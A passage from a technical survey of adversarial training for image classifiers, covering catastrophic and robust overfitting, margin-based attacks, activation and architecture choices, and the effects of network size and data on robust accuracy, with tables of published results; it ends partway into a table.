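If the loss is exactly linear, the gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example of PGD on a square, the gradient was (1, −0.2) at the centre and (0.1, −1) at the bad starting point. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.29, so the penalty would be 0.71. Training with GradAlign takes longer because the weight update has to differentiate through input gradients.

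*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that aligning the network's scores instead of its gradients works better and halves the training time. It also finds that simply adding noise to the image before the attack can prevent the collapse. Based on its tests, the paper attributes this to better local linearity rather than more varied training data, a finding that supports the explanation from 2020.

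Another remedy is to choose a better starting point. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* starts from perturbations saved earlier in training, which can bring a single step closer to the maximum. But storing them takes memory, since a full set for CIFAR10's training images contains about 154 million numbers.

Catastrophic overfitting has persisted despite these remedies. In June 2026, *SORA* still included plain FGSM training as a baseline to show whether other methods could overcome it.

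### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, removed the inner search altogether. They use the fact that a ReLU layer changes its input in a simple way. If $z$ is the layer's input, there is a vector $v$ of length 1 for which

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = z - v\,(v^\top z)$$

For $z = (3, -4, -3)$, the vector is $v = (0, -0.8, -0.6)$. Then $v^\top z$ is 5, and subtracting $5v = (0, -4, -3)$ from $z$ leaves (3, 0, 0), which is the ReLU output. The vector $v$ comes directly from the forward pass.

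At each layer, Johnson and Rim take the change that the ReLU made, $\text{ReLU}(z)-z$, and pass it through the remaining layers with their activations left out. This gives one vector $\phi_\ell$ of class scores for each layer $\ell$, which they take as a direction in which the network is unusually sensitive. Training adds random multiples of these vectors to the network's scores and penalizes any change in the prediction:

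$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \sum_{\ell} L\big(f(x)+\gamma\phi_\ell,\ \text{softmax}\,f(x)\big), \qquad \gamma \in [-1, 1]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of scores, and the second argument of the loss in the sum is the network's own prediction instead of the true label. Ordinary gradient descent on the weights can minimize the whole expression.

A test of the idea on MNIST used a related calculation, which gives seven directions in the 784-dimensional space of input images. Removing these directions from the perturbations that AutoAttack found reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. So these few directions contain much of what makes the perturbations harmful.

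Each epoch took 12.7 seconds with the new method, while 40-step PGD training took 110.5 seconds, 8.7 times as long. One-step methods are still faster. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with ℓ2 budgets given as a fraction of each image's ℓ2 norm. The two PGD networks and the new method used a budget of 0.075 in training.

| ℓ2 budget | Ordinary training | Without input gradients | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
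|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim regard the new method's match with PGD training at budgets up to 0.02 as their main result. It is less impressive than it sounds, because ordinary training is also within 0.4 points of the best method at those budgets. A budget of 0.02 spread evenly over an average digit changes each pixel by less than two levels out of 255, too little to separate the methods clearly. At the training budget, the new method recovers most of the benefit of PGD training, but at larger budgets PGD training is clearly better. Under ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.15, accuracy was 12.57% with the new method and 47.76% with 40-step PGD training.

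Johnson and Rim acknowledge that their expansion describes the network only close to the original image and that results on MNIST may not carry over to larger images. They chose their network from 25 random initializations by validation accuracy, and they call for replication across random seeds.

The method depends more on architecture than PGD training does. The network must alternate linear layers (with or without an added constant) and a single activation function applied to each value separately. Max-pooling doesn't fit this form, so the paper rewrites it as a combination of ReLU units. The paper suggests that the method could extend to attention layers but doesn't test this.

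### Robust overfitting

Even when an attack finds good perturbations for the training images, the trained network can still do badly on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this gets worse if training continues too long. They lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs, a common schedule, and measured the robust loss on training and test images. After a certain point, the training loss kept falling substantially while the test loss rose, which they called robust overfitting.

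In robust overfitting, the network becomes steadily more robust on the training images, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it loses its robustness to multi-step attacks even on those images. A better inner search alone would not necessarily prevent robust overfitting, since the problem may be in how the network generalizes.

Robey and colleagues measured the size of the effect in experiments with ResNet-18. With ten-step PGD training, robust test accuracy peaked just after the learning rate first fell, at epoch 100. Under a ten-step attack, it was 46.74% at the best checkpoint and 39.90% at the last. Clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point over the same period, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the drop in robust accuracy.

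The usual remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the best checkpoint. In one experiment by Rice and colleagues, with ℓ2 attacks of size 128/255 on CIFAR10, this reduced robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. They report that with early stopping, the original PGD method performed as well as the best methods of the time. Some of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2020 may therefore have come from comparing new methods with PGD networks that had trained for too long.

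More data also helps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR10 for 400 epochs, with and without 20 million generated images. Without the generated images, the best checkpoints came at epochs 86 and 88, but with them the best came at the end of training, and stopping early brought little benefit.

### An attacker who maximizes the wrong quantity

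Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the min-max objective itself. The attacker wants the network to make a mistake, but PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose there are four classes, the first is correct, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

| Perturbation | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.347 | Correct |
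| B | 0.49, 0.51, 0, 0 | 0.713 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses A and fails, although B would have succeeded. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the prediction is wrong only when another class has a higher probability.

This conflict can arise only when the loss is between log 2, or 0.693, and $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. As in the 2017 bound, a wrong prediction means a loss of at least log 2. A right prediction gives the correct class a probability of at least $1/K$, so the loss is at most $\log K$. A loss between these values could come from either a right or a wrong prediction. With two classes the range disappears, and maximizing cross-entropy is the same as maximizing the chance of a mistake. With ten classes the range extends to 2.303, and with 1,000 classes to 6.9.

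The problem can occur even when the classifier is linear and the attack finds the exact maximum. Robey and colleagues give an example with three classes and scores of $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. At the point (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The perturbation (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy, 0.970, but the scores become (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives a lower loss, 0.920, but the scores become about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier wrongly predicts the third class.

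To avoid this, Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective, the margin by which a wrong class $j$ beats the correct one:

$$M_j(\theta, x+\delta, y) = z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$$

Their attack, called BETA, maximizes $M_j$ separately for each wrong class and returns the perturbation with the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, the perturbation that attains it fools the network, and if it is negative, no perturbation in the ball can. This holds only for the true maximum, which gradient search on a deep network still isn't guaranteed to find.

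The defender continues to minimize cross-entropy, because the error count has no useful gradient. Training then has two objectives:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big], \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \max_{j\neq y} M_j(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The usual formulation is a zero-sum game, meaning any gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the defender. Here the players optimize different quantities, so the game isn't zero-sum.

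Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that using cross-entropy for both players removes all guarantees on robustness. The true maximum of the cross-entropy is at least as large as its value at any perturbation that fools the network, even if the maximum occurs at a different perturbation. The bound from the 2017 objective therefore still holds, although it is useless once the robust loss exceeds 0.693. Their criticism is strongest for networks with moderately high losses, and for tests that count mistakes only at the perturbation PGD returns.

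The table compares ten-step PGD training with training on ten-step BETA attacks, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training and checkpoint | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, best | 83.71% | 46.74% | 45.91% | 43.64% | 44.36% |
| PGD, last | 83.21% | 39.90% | 39.45% | 40.21% | 42.62% |
| BETA, best | 85.37% | 45.67% | 45.22% | 44.54% | 44.32% |
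| BETA, last | 85.30% | 45.39% | 45.00% | 44.36% | 44.12% |

Under ten-step PGD, the network trained with BETA lost only 0.28 points of accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, while the PGD-trained network lost 6.84. The claim that the new formulation eliminates robust overfitting is based on this difference. But the two networks are nearly equally robust at their best checkpoints, so stopping PGD training early gives about the same robustness as BETA. At that point, BETA's remaining advantage is 1.7 points of clean accuracy.

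Auto-PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, yet it left the last PGD-trained checkpoint with 42.62% accuracy, three points more than 40-step PGD did. Measured with Auto-PGD, the PGD-trained network lost only 1.74 points to robust overfitting. Every figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lowest in each row is the best estimate. By these estimates, robust accuracy falls from 43.64% to 39.45% with PGD training and from 44.32% to 44.12% with BETA training. The fall with PGD training remains, but it is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

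The experiment also doesn't show that the change of loss was responsible. For ten classes, BETA runs nine attacks per image, so with ten steps per attack it needs 90 steps where PGD needs 10. A fairer test would give PGD nine restarts. Wang and colleagues largely removed robust overfitting with more data, which suggests that cross-entropy attacks aren't its only cause.

On nine leading CIFAR10 networks that were already trained, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's result and ran about five times faster on average. Auto-PGD with targeted losses and the same number of steps came at least as close on every network. AutoAttack found the lowest accuracy on all nine.

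## From 2019: changing the network's design under the same objective

Robey and colleagues kept the same ResNet-18 but changed what the attacker maximizes. Other researchers continued to use PGD training and varied the network's activation functions, the depth and width of its parts, the layout of its blocks, or the architecture family.

A redesigned network may be more robust because it has a lower $V$, the best attainable robust loss. Even with the same $V$, it may be more robust because good weights are easier to find or because it generalizes better from training images to new ones. Redesigned networks also often have more weights or need more arithmetic than the old ones, and some are trained with a better recipe. We can attribute a gain in robustness to the design only if these other differences are small or known.

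### Smooth activation functions

The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 as its input $u$ crosses zero. Parametric softplus rounds off this corner:

$$f(u) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha u}), \qquad f'(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha u}}$$

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that the jump in ReLU's slope at $u$ = 0 harms both loops of adversarial training. With α = 10, the value they chose, softplus has a slope of 0.38 at $u$ = −0.05 and 0.62 at $u$ = 0.05, where ReLU has slopes of 0 and 1.

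A made-up loss with one input and two ReLU units shows how the jump can mislead the attack. For δ between −0.1 and 0.1, let the loss be

$$-\text{ReLU}(\delta + 0.02) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(\delta - 0.02)$$

At δ = 0 only the first unit is active, so the gradient is −1. A one-step attack moves to δ = −0.1 and raises the loss by 0.02. A step in the other direction would have raised the loss by 0.06 by switching on the second unit, but at δ = 0 that unit is just below its threshold and adds nothing to the gradient. If the attacker uses softplus slopes on the same network, the gradient is −0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 0.35, so the step goes in the better direction.

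In the outer loop, bends in the loss can make the weight gradient inaccurate when the attack ends slightly off the maximum. Softplus reduces this risk because, with α = 10, an error of 0.01 in a unit's input changes the unit's slope by at most 0.025.

Xie and colleagues tested the two effects separately, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. They trained against a one-step attack from a random start and tested with 200 steps of PGD. They used ReLU in every forward pass and the slope of softplus only in backpropagation.

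| Softplus slopes used for | Clean | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| The attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| The weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks still compute ordinary ReLU functions, so they have the same architecture and the same $V$. The 3.9-point gain can only come from better weights found in training. The loss on the training examples also fell from 2.71 to 2.59 when only the weight update used the smoother slopes.

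Using more computation for ReLU training didn't have the same effect. A second attack step raised robust accuracy by just 0.6 points. Doubling the number of epochs lowered the training loss to 2.62 but reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

Xie and colleagues then replaced ReLU in the forward pass too. Accuracy under PGD was 38.7% with parametric softplus and 42.3% with SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. The SiLU network's clean accuracy was 69.7%. A ReLU network three times as deep reached 39.4% under PGD.

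Smooth activations differ from ReLU in other ways, such as producing nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To rule out that explanation, Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that is exactly zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested ELU, whose slope is continuous only when its one constant is 1. Raising that constant to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. The same change to CELU, a version of ELU that stays smooth, lowered it by 0.5 points. The difference between these two drops is hard to explain without smoothness.

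One weakness of the ImageNet experiments is that they tested robustness only against PGD. The SiLU network's accuracy settled at 42.3% as the number of steps rose from 50 to 200, so PGD had probably converged, but an attack with a different loss could still find more mistakes.

### Why the activation results disagree on CIFAR10

On CIFAR10, Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on one-step attacks at ε = 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, by 0.7. But SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. The SiLU network's error on its own training set was 4.1% higher, so it had underfit the training images, and overfitting can't explain its worse result.

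*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the opposite for SiLU on the same data set and ε. SiLU was the best activation tested, gaining 0.8 points without extra unlabelled images and 1.13 points with them. The ranking of the other functions changed between the two settings, and the paper concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice".

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, traced part of the disagreement to weight decay. They tried three weight decay values for each activation function and compared the functions at their best settings. Smooth functions did well only if weight decay was not applied to the learned scales and shifts of batch normalization. Even then, ReLU was usually at least as good under a standard recipe of 100 epochs. SiLU did better than ReLU under a recipe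 with 400 epochs, larger batches and weight averaging.

The benefit of a smooth activation therefore depends on the training recipe. The one-step training attack may explain part of the large ImageNet gain, since a ten-step attack can correct a poor first step. It can't explain all of the gain, because the CIFAR10 experiment in which SiLU did poorly also used a one-step attack.

### Depth and width in different stages

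A wide residual network for CIFAR10 processes the image in three stages. The second and third stages each begin by halving the height and width of the image's internal representation, from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 and then to 8 × 8. The usual design gives each stage the same number of blocks and the same widening factor. In WRN-34-10, each stage has 5 blocks and a widening factor of 10.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked whether this is the best way to distribute the layers. They trained 125 versions of the network, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, using ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The standard 5-5-5 layout ranked 45th under a 20-step attack. The best layout was 9-7-1, which has about half as many weights as 5-5-5, and the top five all had one or three blocks in the last stage. Among networks with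 about 20 million weights, robust accuracy varied by about six points.

Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. Reducing its widening factor from 10 to 4 removed 63% of the network's weights and gave about the same robust accuracy as the best depth layout. Removing the last stage, however, made the network about two points less robust than the standard one. The researchers also tried all 25 combinations of their five best depth and width settings, and none beat narrowing the last stage alone.

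They chose these layouts by accuracy on the test set, which tends to overstate how well the chosen layouts perform. Their follow-up comparison is therefore more useful. They doubled all the widths of the narrowed network, to 20-20-8, and compared the result, WRN-34-R, with WRN-34-12, which has the usual equal widths and almost the same number of weights (66.5 million against 68.1 million). The table gives CIFAR10 accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

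| Training | WRN-34-12 | WRN-34-R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 points |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 points |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 points |
| With 500,000 extra images | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 points |

WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 have nearly the same number of weights, but WRN-34-R needs about twice as much arithmetic. A convolution applies each weight at every position, so a weight in the first stage is used 16 times as often as one in the last. Huang, Lu and colleagues measured 19.1 billion operations per image for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12. They also trained WRN-46-14, an equal-width network that needs 18.6 billion operations and has 128 million weights, compared with 68 million for WRN-34-R. Under TRADES, WRN-34-R was 1.26 points more robust than WRN-34-12 but only 0.60 points more robust than WRN-46-14, so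 about half of its advantage remains when arithmetic is matched instead of weights.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also applied the rule to other networks. On VGG-11 it removed over a third of the weights and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.84% to 40.65%. Their results for DenseNet-121 and for a network found by automated search are less certain. The published table has identical AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner figures for the two redesigned networks, so one set may be a copying error.

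### A partial explanation from Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A small constant limits what an attacker can do. For a network with independent Gaussian weights, Huang, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected constant:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

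Here $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its weights. With $\sigma_j$ fixed, doubling every width multiplies each factor by √2, so over 34 layers the bound grows by a factor of about 130,000.

This overstates the danger of width. Common initialization methods make $\sigma_j$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{h}$, which cancels the growth. After training, the weights are no longer independent Gaussian numbers. The formula is also the same for every stage, so it can't explain why the last one is special.

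Measurements on trained networks are more helpful. Huang, Wang and colleagues used PGD to estimate how strongly each block's output responds to a change in the image. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive, but not the network as a whole. Narrowing the last stage made the whole network less sensitive and its predictions more stable. They suggest that the last stage has this effect because it is closest to the output. This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture.

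### Blocks and scaling at matched compute

Huang, Lu and colleagues then trained more than 1,200 networks with different depths, widths and block designs. Most of their experiments used TRADES on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255. Strictly, TRADES changes the objective, because it minimizes the loss on clean images plus a penalty for how far an attack can move the predictions. But they found the same ranking when they repeated the main comparison with standard PGD training.

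To compare depth and width, they held the amount of arithmetic fixed. Robustness was highest when the ratio of the total number of blocks to the sum of the widening factors was about 7 to 3, and it dropped quickly beyond that ratio. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so by this standard it is much too wide and shallow. For the same amount of arithmetic, the rule gives three stages of 14, 14 and 7 blocks, with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. The smaller last stage is consistent with the findings from 2021.

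Their block experiments kept every network between 262 and 270 million weights and at about 39 billion operations. The table shows CIFAR10 accuracy under a 40-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic block, as in wide residual networks | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck block, which narrows the representation and then widens it again | 55.07% |
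| Convolution split into parallel groups | 55.53% |
| Groups that also feed into one another | 56.94% |
| Modified squeeze-and-excitation | 57.78% |

The total gain is 3.3 points, and the standard deviations over repeated runs were below 0.3. Squeeze-and-excitation multiplies each channel by a factor computed from the whole image. In ordinary training it usually helps, but here the standard version lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Adding a shortcut around it made it raise accuracy instead. So a design that helps in ordinary training doesn't always help in adversarial training, even though most of the changes in the table came from ordinary training.

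### Automated search

Architecture search uses an algorithm, instead of a human designer, to try many layouts. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) used it to look for robust networks. The search covered only the connections and operations inside a repeated cell, while people still chose the overall depth and width. According to *AutoML* (2019), a survey of automated machine learning, the main finding was that densely connected cells tend to be more robust.

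This tendency didn't make the resulting network, RobNet, more robust than a standard one in a later test. Huang, Lu and colleagues retrained it under TRADES on CIFAR10, alongside networks from two other searches, AdvRush and RACL. The networks compared each had 32 to 37 million weights and needed about 5 billion operations. Under AutoAttack, RobNet kept 47.48% accuracy, RACL 51.37% and AdvRush 52.90%, while the hand-designed WRN-28-10 kept 51.66%. RobNet may have suited its original training settings better than these, but if its advantage disappears under another recipe, the search didn't find a generally robust design.

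Search also takes a lot of compute, since adversarial training multiplies the amount needed to evaluate each candidate. And it produces a network without showing which of its features helped, whereas controlled experiments can isolate a feature's effect by changing one at a time.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses an operation called attention to combine information across them. In 2021, several papers reported that transformers resisted attacks better than convolutional networks did. The networks in these comparisons often also differed in size, data augmentation and pre-training.

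Bai, Mei, Yuille and Xie raised this objection in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on ImageNet with PGD at ε = 4/255. ResNet-50 with ReLU was clearly less robust than DeiT-S. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the smooth activation that transformers normally use, made the two about equally robust. The original gap did come from a difference in design, but in the activation function rather than in attention.

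Giving both families the same recipe can also be unfair. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal found that the heavy data augmentation recommended for ordinary transformer training works poorly in adversarial training. Transformers became considerably more robust when they dropped it, raised ε gradually and increased the weight decay. A comparison that used the usual transformer recipe for both families would therefore underrate the transformers.

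In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. Both normally begin with a patch stem, a single layer that turns each separate patch of the image into a vector. The researchers replaced it with a convolutional stem, a short series of small, overlapping convolutions. This made both families more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and the gains were even larger for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which weren't used in training. With the new stem, ConvNeXt was the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks across the sizes they compared, while the transformer was the most robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

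By then, neither convolutional nor attention-based networks had a general advantage. Details that either can adopt, such as the activation and the stem, mattered at least as much as the choice between them.

### Combining the rules

*Robust Principles* (2023) tests whether these changes help more together than separately. It combines three rules: keep depth and width within a certain range, use a convolutional stem, and build the blocks with squeeze-and-excitation and smooth activations. The paper applies them to residual networks with 26 to 267 million weights, using several methods of adversarial training.

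| Data set and network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, WRN-70-16 | 65.02% | 66.33% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 37.77% | 38.73% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 39.78% | 46.26% |
| ImageNet, WRN-101-2 | 42.00% | 48.94% |

These are accuracies under AutoAttack, at ε = 8/255 on the CIFAR data sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The CIFAR gains of about one point came on top of a strong recipe that adds generated training images, so the rules help even when training is already good. The ImageNet gains are several times larger, but they don't show that depth, width or the stem matter more there, because Xie and colleagues had already gained 9.3 points under PGD on ImageNet by changing only the activation.

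The use of squeeze-and-excitation also conflicts with the finding by Huang, Lu and colleagues that the standard version hurts. The two studies differed in the rest of the block, the activation and the training recipe, so each finding could be right in its own setting.

The best ResNet-50 layout in *RobArch* (2023) changes the number of blocks in the four stages from 3-4-6-3 to 5-8-13-1, which again shrinks the last stage. But combining the paper's three best individual changes to the widths made the network less robust, so designers have to test combinations as well as individual changes.

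### A module that helps after its removal

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module after the last block of a network. It selects some of the channels with a learned mask and computes a scaling factor for them:

$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

Here $s_1$ is the total size of all the activations and $s_2$ is the total in the selected channels. If $s_1$ is 100 and $s_2$ is 30, $f$ is 0.74. The module then multiplies the selected channels by $1-f$, or 0.26, and the others by $f$, or 0.74. During training it also produces an amplified version by multiplying the selected channels by $1+f$ and the others by $2-f$.

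Gonçalves and colleagues changed the objective as well as the design, adding two losses that use the amplified network as a bad example. The first penalizes the attenuated network whenever it does worse than the amplified network on an attacked image. The second pulls the attenuated network's scores for the clean and attacked images together, and away from the amplified network's scores.

They also tested the trained network with the module switched off, which helps separate the two changes. The figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255, with ten-step PGD training.

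| Network at test time | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the module | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with the module, module on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| Trained with the module, module off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |

With the module off, the network has the original architecture, yet it keeps 2.4 of the 3.0 points gained under AutoAttack. Most of the improvement therefore comes from weights in an ordinary ResNet-18 that standard PGD training had not produced. The extra losses account for a good part of the improvement. Without the first one, AutoAttack accuracy was 45.41% even with the module on.

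Switching the module on raises accuracy by 7.1 points under PGD but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack. The module seems mainly to weaken the cross-entropy PGD attack. Although Gonçalves and colleagues ran checks for obfuscated gradients, the PGD figures for this design deserve little weight. Their comparison includes two clearer cases, the 2021 modules CAS and CIFS, which raised accuracy under 20-step PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack.

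### Separating design from size, data and recipe

The strongest evidence for changing the design is RobustResNet-A1, a network that Huang, Lu and colleagues built from their block and scaling rules. It needs about as much arithmetic as WRN-28-10 but has roughly half as many weights (19.2 million against 36.5 million). The table compares the two on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Training | WRN-28-10 | RobustResNet-A1 | Difference |
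|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 100 epochs | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.76 points |
| Improved recipe | 57.50% | 59.39% | 1.89 points |
| Improved recipe and 500,000 extra images | 62.80% | 63.70% | 0.90 points |

The redesigned network is ahead in every row, so its advantage doesn't depend on one recipe, and a larger size can't explain it. Under the first recipe it beat WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights and kept 52.80% accuracy under attack.

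The same table supports the opposite view when read from top to bottom. With no change in its design, WRN-28-10 gains 11 points, which is four times the largest difference between the two networks. The new design's advantage also shrinks by two-thirds as training improves. Among larger networks, the advantage over WRN-70-16 similarly falls from 3.5 points to 1.0 with the improved recipe. A poor recipe may simply hurt some designs more than others. The first row used the same low weight decay that Pang and colleagues had found held back a wide residual network.

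The WRN-28-10 figures in the lower two rows come from other papers, so the recipes match only approximately. A better experiment would compare designs with the same number of weights and the same amount of arithmetic, tune the recipe separately for each design, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Huang, Lu and colleagues did part of this for activations by tuning the weight decay for each one, and the apparent advantage of smooth functions mostly disappeared under the basic recipe.

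Few of these papers report robust loss on the training images, which would also help compare designs. If two designs reach the same training loss and differ only on new images, they differ in how well they generalize. If one has a higher training loss, either its $V$ is higher or training failed to find its good weights.

Tests that keep the architecture fixed can sometimes show whether a gain came from easier training or a lower $V$. Xie and colleagues gained 5.7 points by switching to softplus completely. Using softplus only in backpropagation gave 3.9 of those points, so at least two-thirds of the gain came from easier training. The other 1.8 points could reflect a lower $V$ or the use of gradients that match the function being trained. Nobody has measured $V$ for networks like these, because that would require finding the best possible weights.

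## From 2020: network size, data and compute

Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that network capacity was crucial for robustness, although making their CIFAR10 network ten times wider raised accuracy under the strongest attack by only two percentage points. Since 2020, researchers have trained networks with hundreds of millions of weights on thousands of times as many images as CIFAR10 contains. Their results give a better idea of how much robustness depends on network size, data and computation.

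### Larger networks under similar recipes

The most useful comparisons are between WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16. The first number in each name is the number of layers, and the second is the widening factor. Both networks have three stages, with four blocks per stage in WRN-28-10 and 11 in WRN-70-16. The widening factor multiplies the basic widths of 16, 32 and 64 channels, so the last stage has 640 channels in WRN-28-10 and 1,024 in WRN-70-16. The larger network has 267 million weights, about seven times as many as the smaller one.

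Gowal and colleagues trained both networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* in 2020, and again in 2021 with computer-generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues did the same in 2023. The table shows CIFAR10 accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The first row comes from RobustBench and the other two from a list by Robey and colleagues.

| Training | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Difference |
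|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020, extra photographs | 62.80% | 65.88% | 3.08 points |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021, generated images | 63.44% | 66.11% | 2.67 points |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023, generated images | 67.31% | 70.69% | 3.38 points |

Using seven times as many weights raised robust accuracy by about three percentage points in each comparison. The gain in the third row slightly overstates the effect of size, because Wang and colleagues used 50 million generated images for the larger network and 20 million for the smaller one.

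A larger network may help less when data is scarce. Without extra photographs, the 2020 recipe gave 56.86% for WRN-34-20 and 57.20% for WRN-70-16. This comparison is a weaker test because WRN-34-20 is already large, with about 185 million weights. The extra photographs alone raised the accuracy of WRN-70-16 by 8.7 points, almost three times the gain from the larger network.

Changes in training can matter just as much. On the late-2020 leaderboard, WRN-34-10 had 44.04% robust accuracy with the 2017 method and 56.17% with adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains against harmful changes to the weights. Neither used extra data. Robey and colleagues also list two WRN-70-16 networks from one 2021 paper, with accuracies of 64.25% and 66.58%. A WRN-106-16 from the same paper scored 64.64%, so the deepest of the three was not the most robust.

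### What extra width does

Wu and colleagues separated two effects of width in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). A network withstands an attack if it classifies the clean image correctly and keeps the same prediction when the attacker alters the image. Wu and colleagues call the second property perturbation stability. Wider networks had better clean accuracy but worse stability, so robust accuracy could rise or fall. In the 2017 results, the wide network also had better clean accuracy but kept a slightly smaller share of its correct predictions under attack.

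Wu and colleagues support this with a theory of very wide networks, in which the output becomes more sensitive to the input as width grows. They propose penalizing unstable predictions more heavily in wider networks, and found that the best setting for this penalty in the TRADES loss depends on width. A study that uses one setting for every network can therefore make width look useless only because the setting doesn't suit the wide networks.

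### Why robust learning can need more examples

A 2018 sample-complexity result by Schmidt and colleagues gives one reason why data matters so much. They study two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where the coordinates of $\mu$ have typical size 1. Each example is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

A simple way to learn a linear classifier is to average the $n$ training examples after reversing the sign of those in the second class:

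$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

This gives $\mu$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. On a clean test point, the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels. But an ℓ∞ attacker can subtract $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin, as in the earlier analysis of linear classifiers. The ℓ1 norm adds up absolute values, so the noise doesn't cancel, and every noisy weight helps the attacker.

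For a numerical example, we use 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR10 image, and σ = 3. The attacker has ε = 0.5, half the distance from zero to each coordinate of the centre.

| Training examples | Average clean margin | Standard deviation of margin | Attacker can subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
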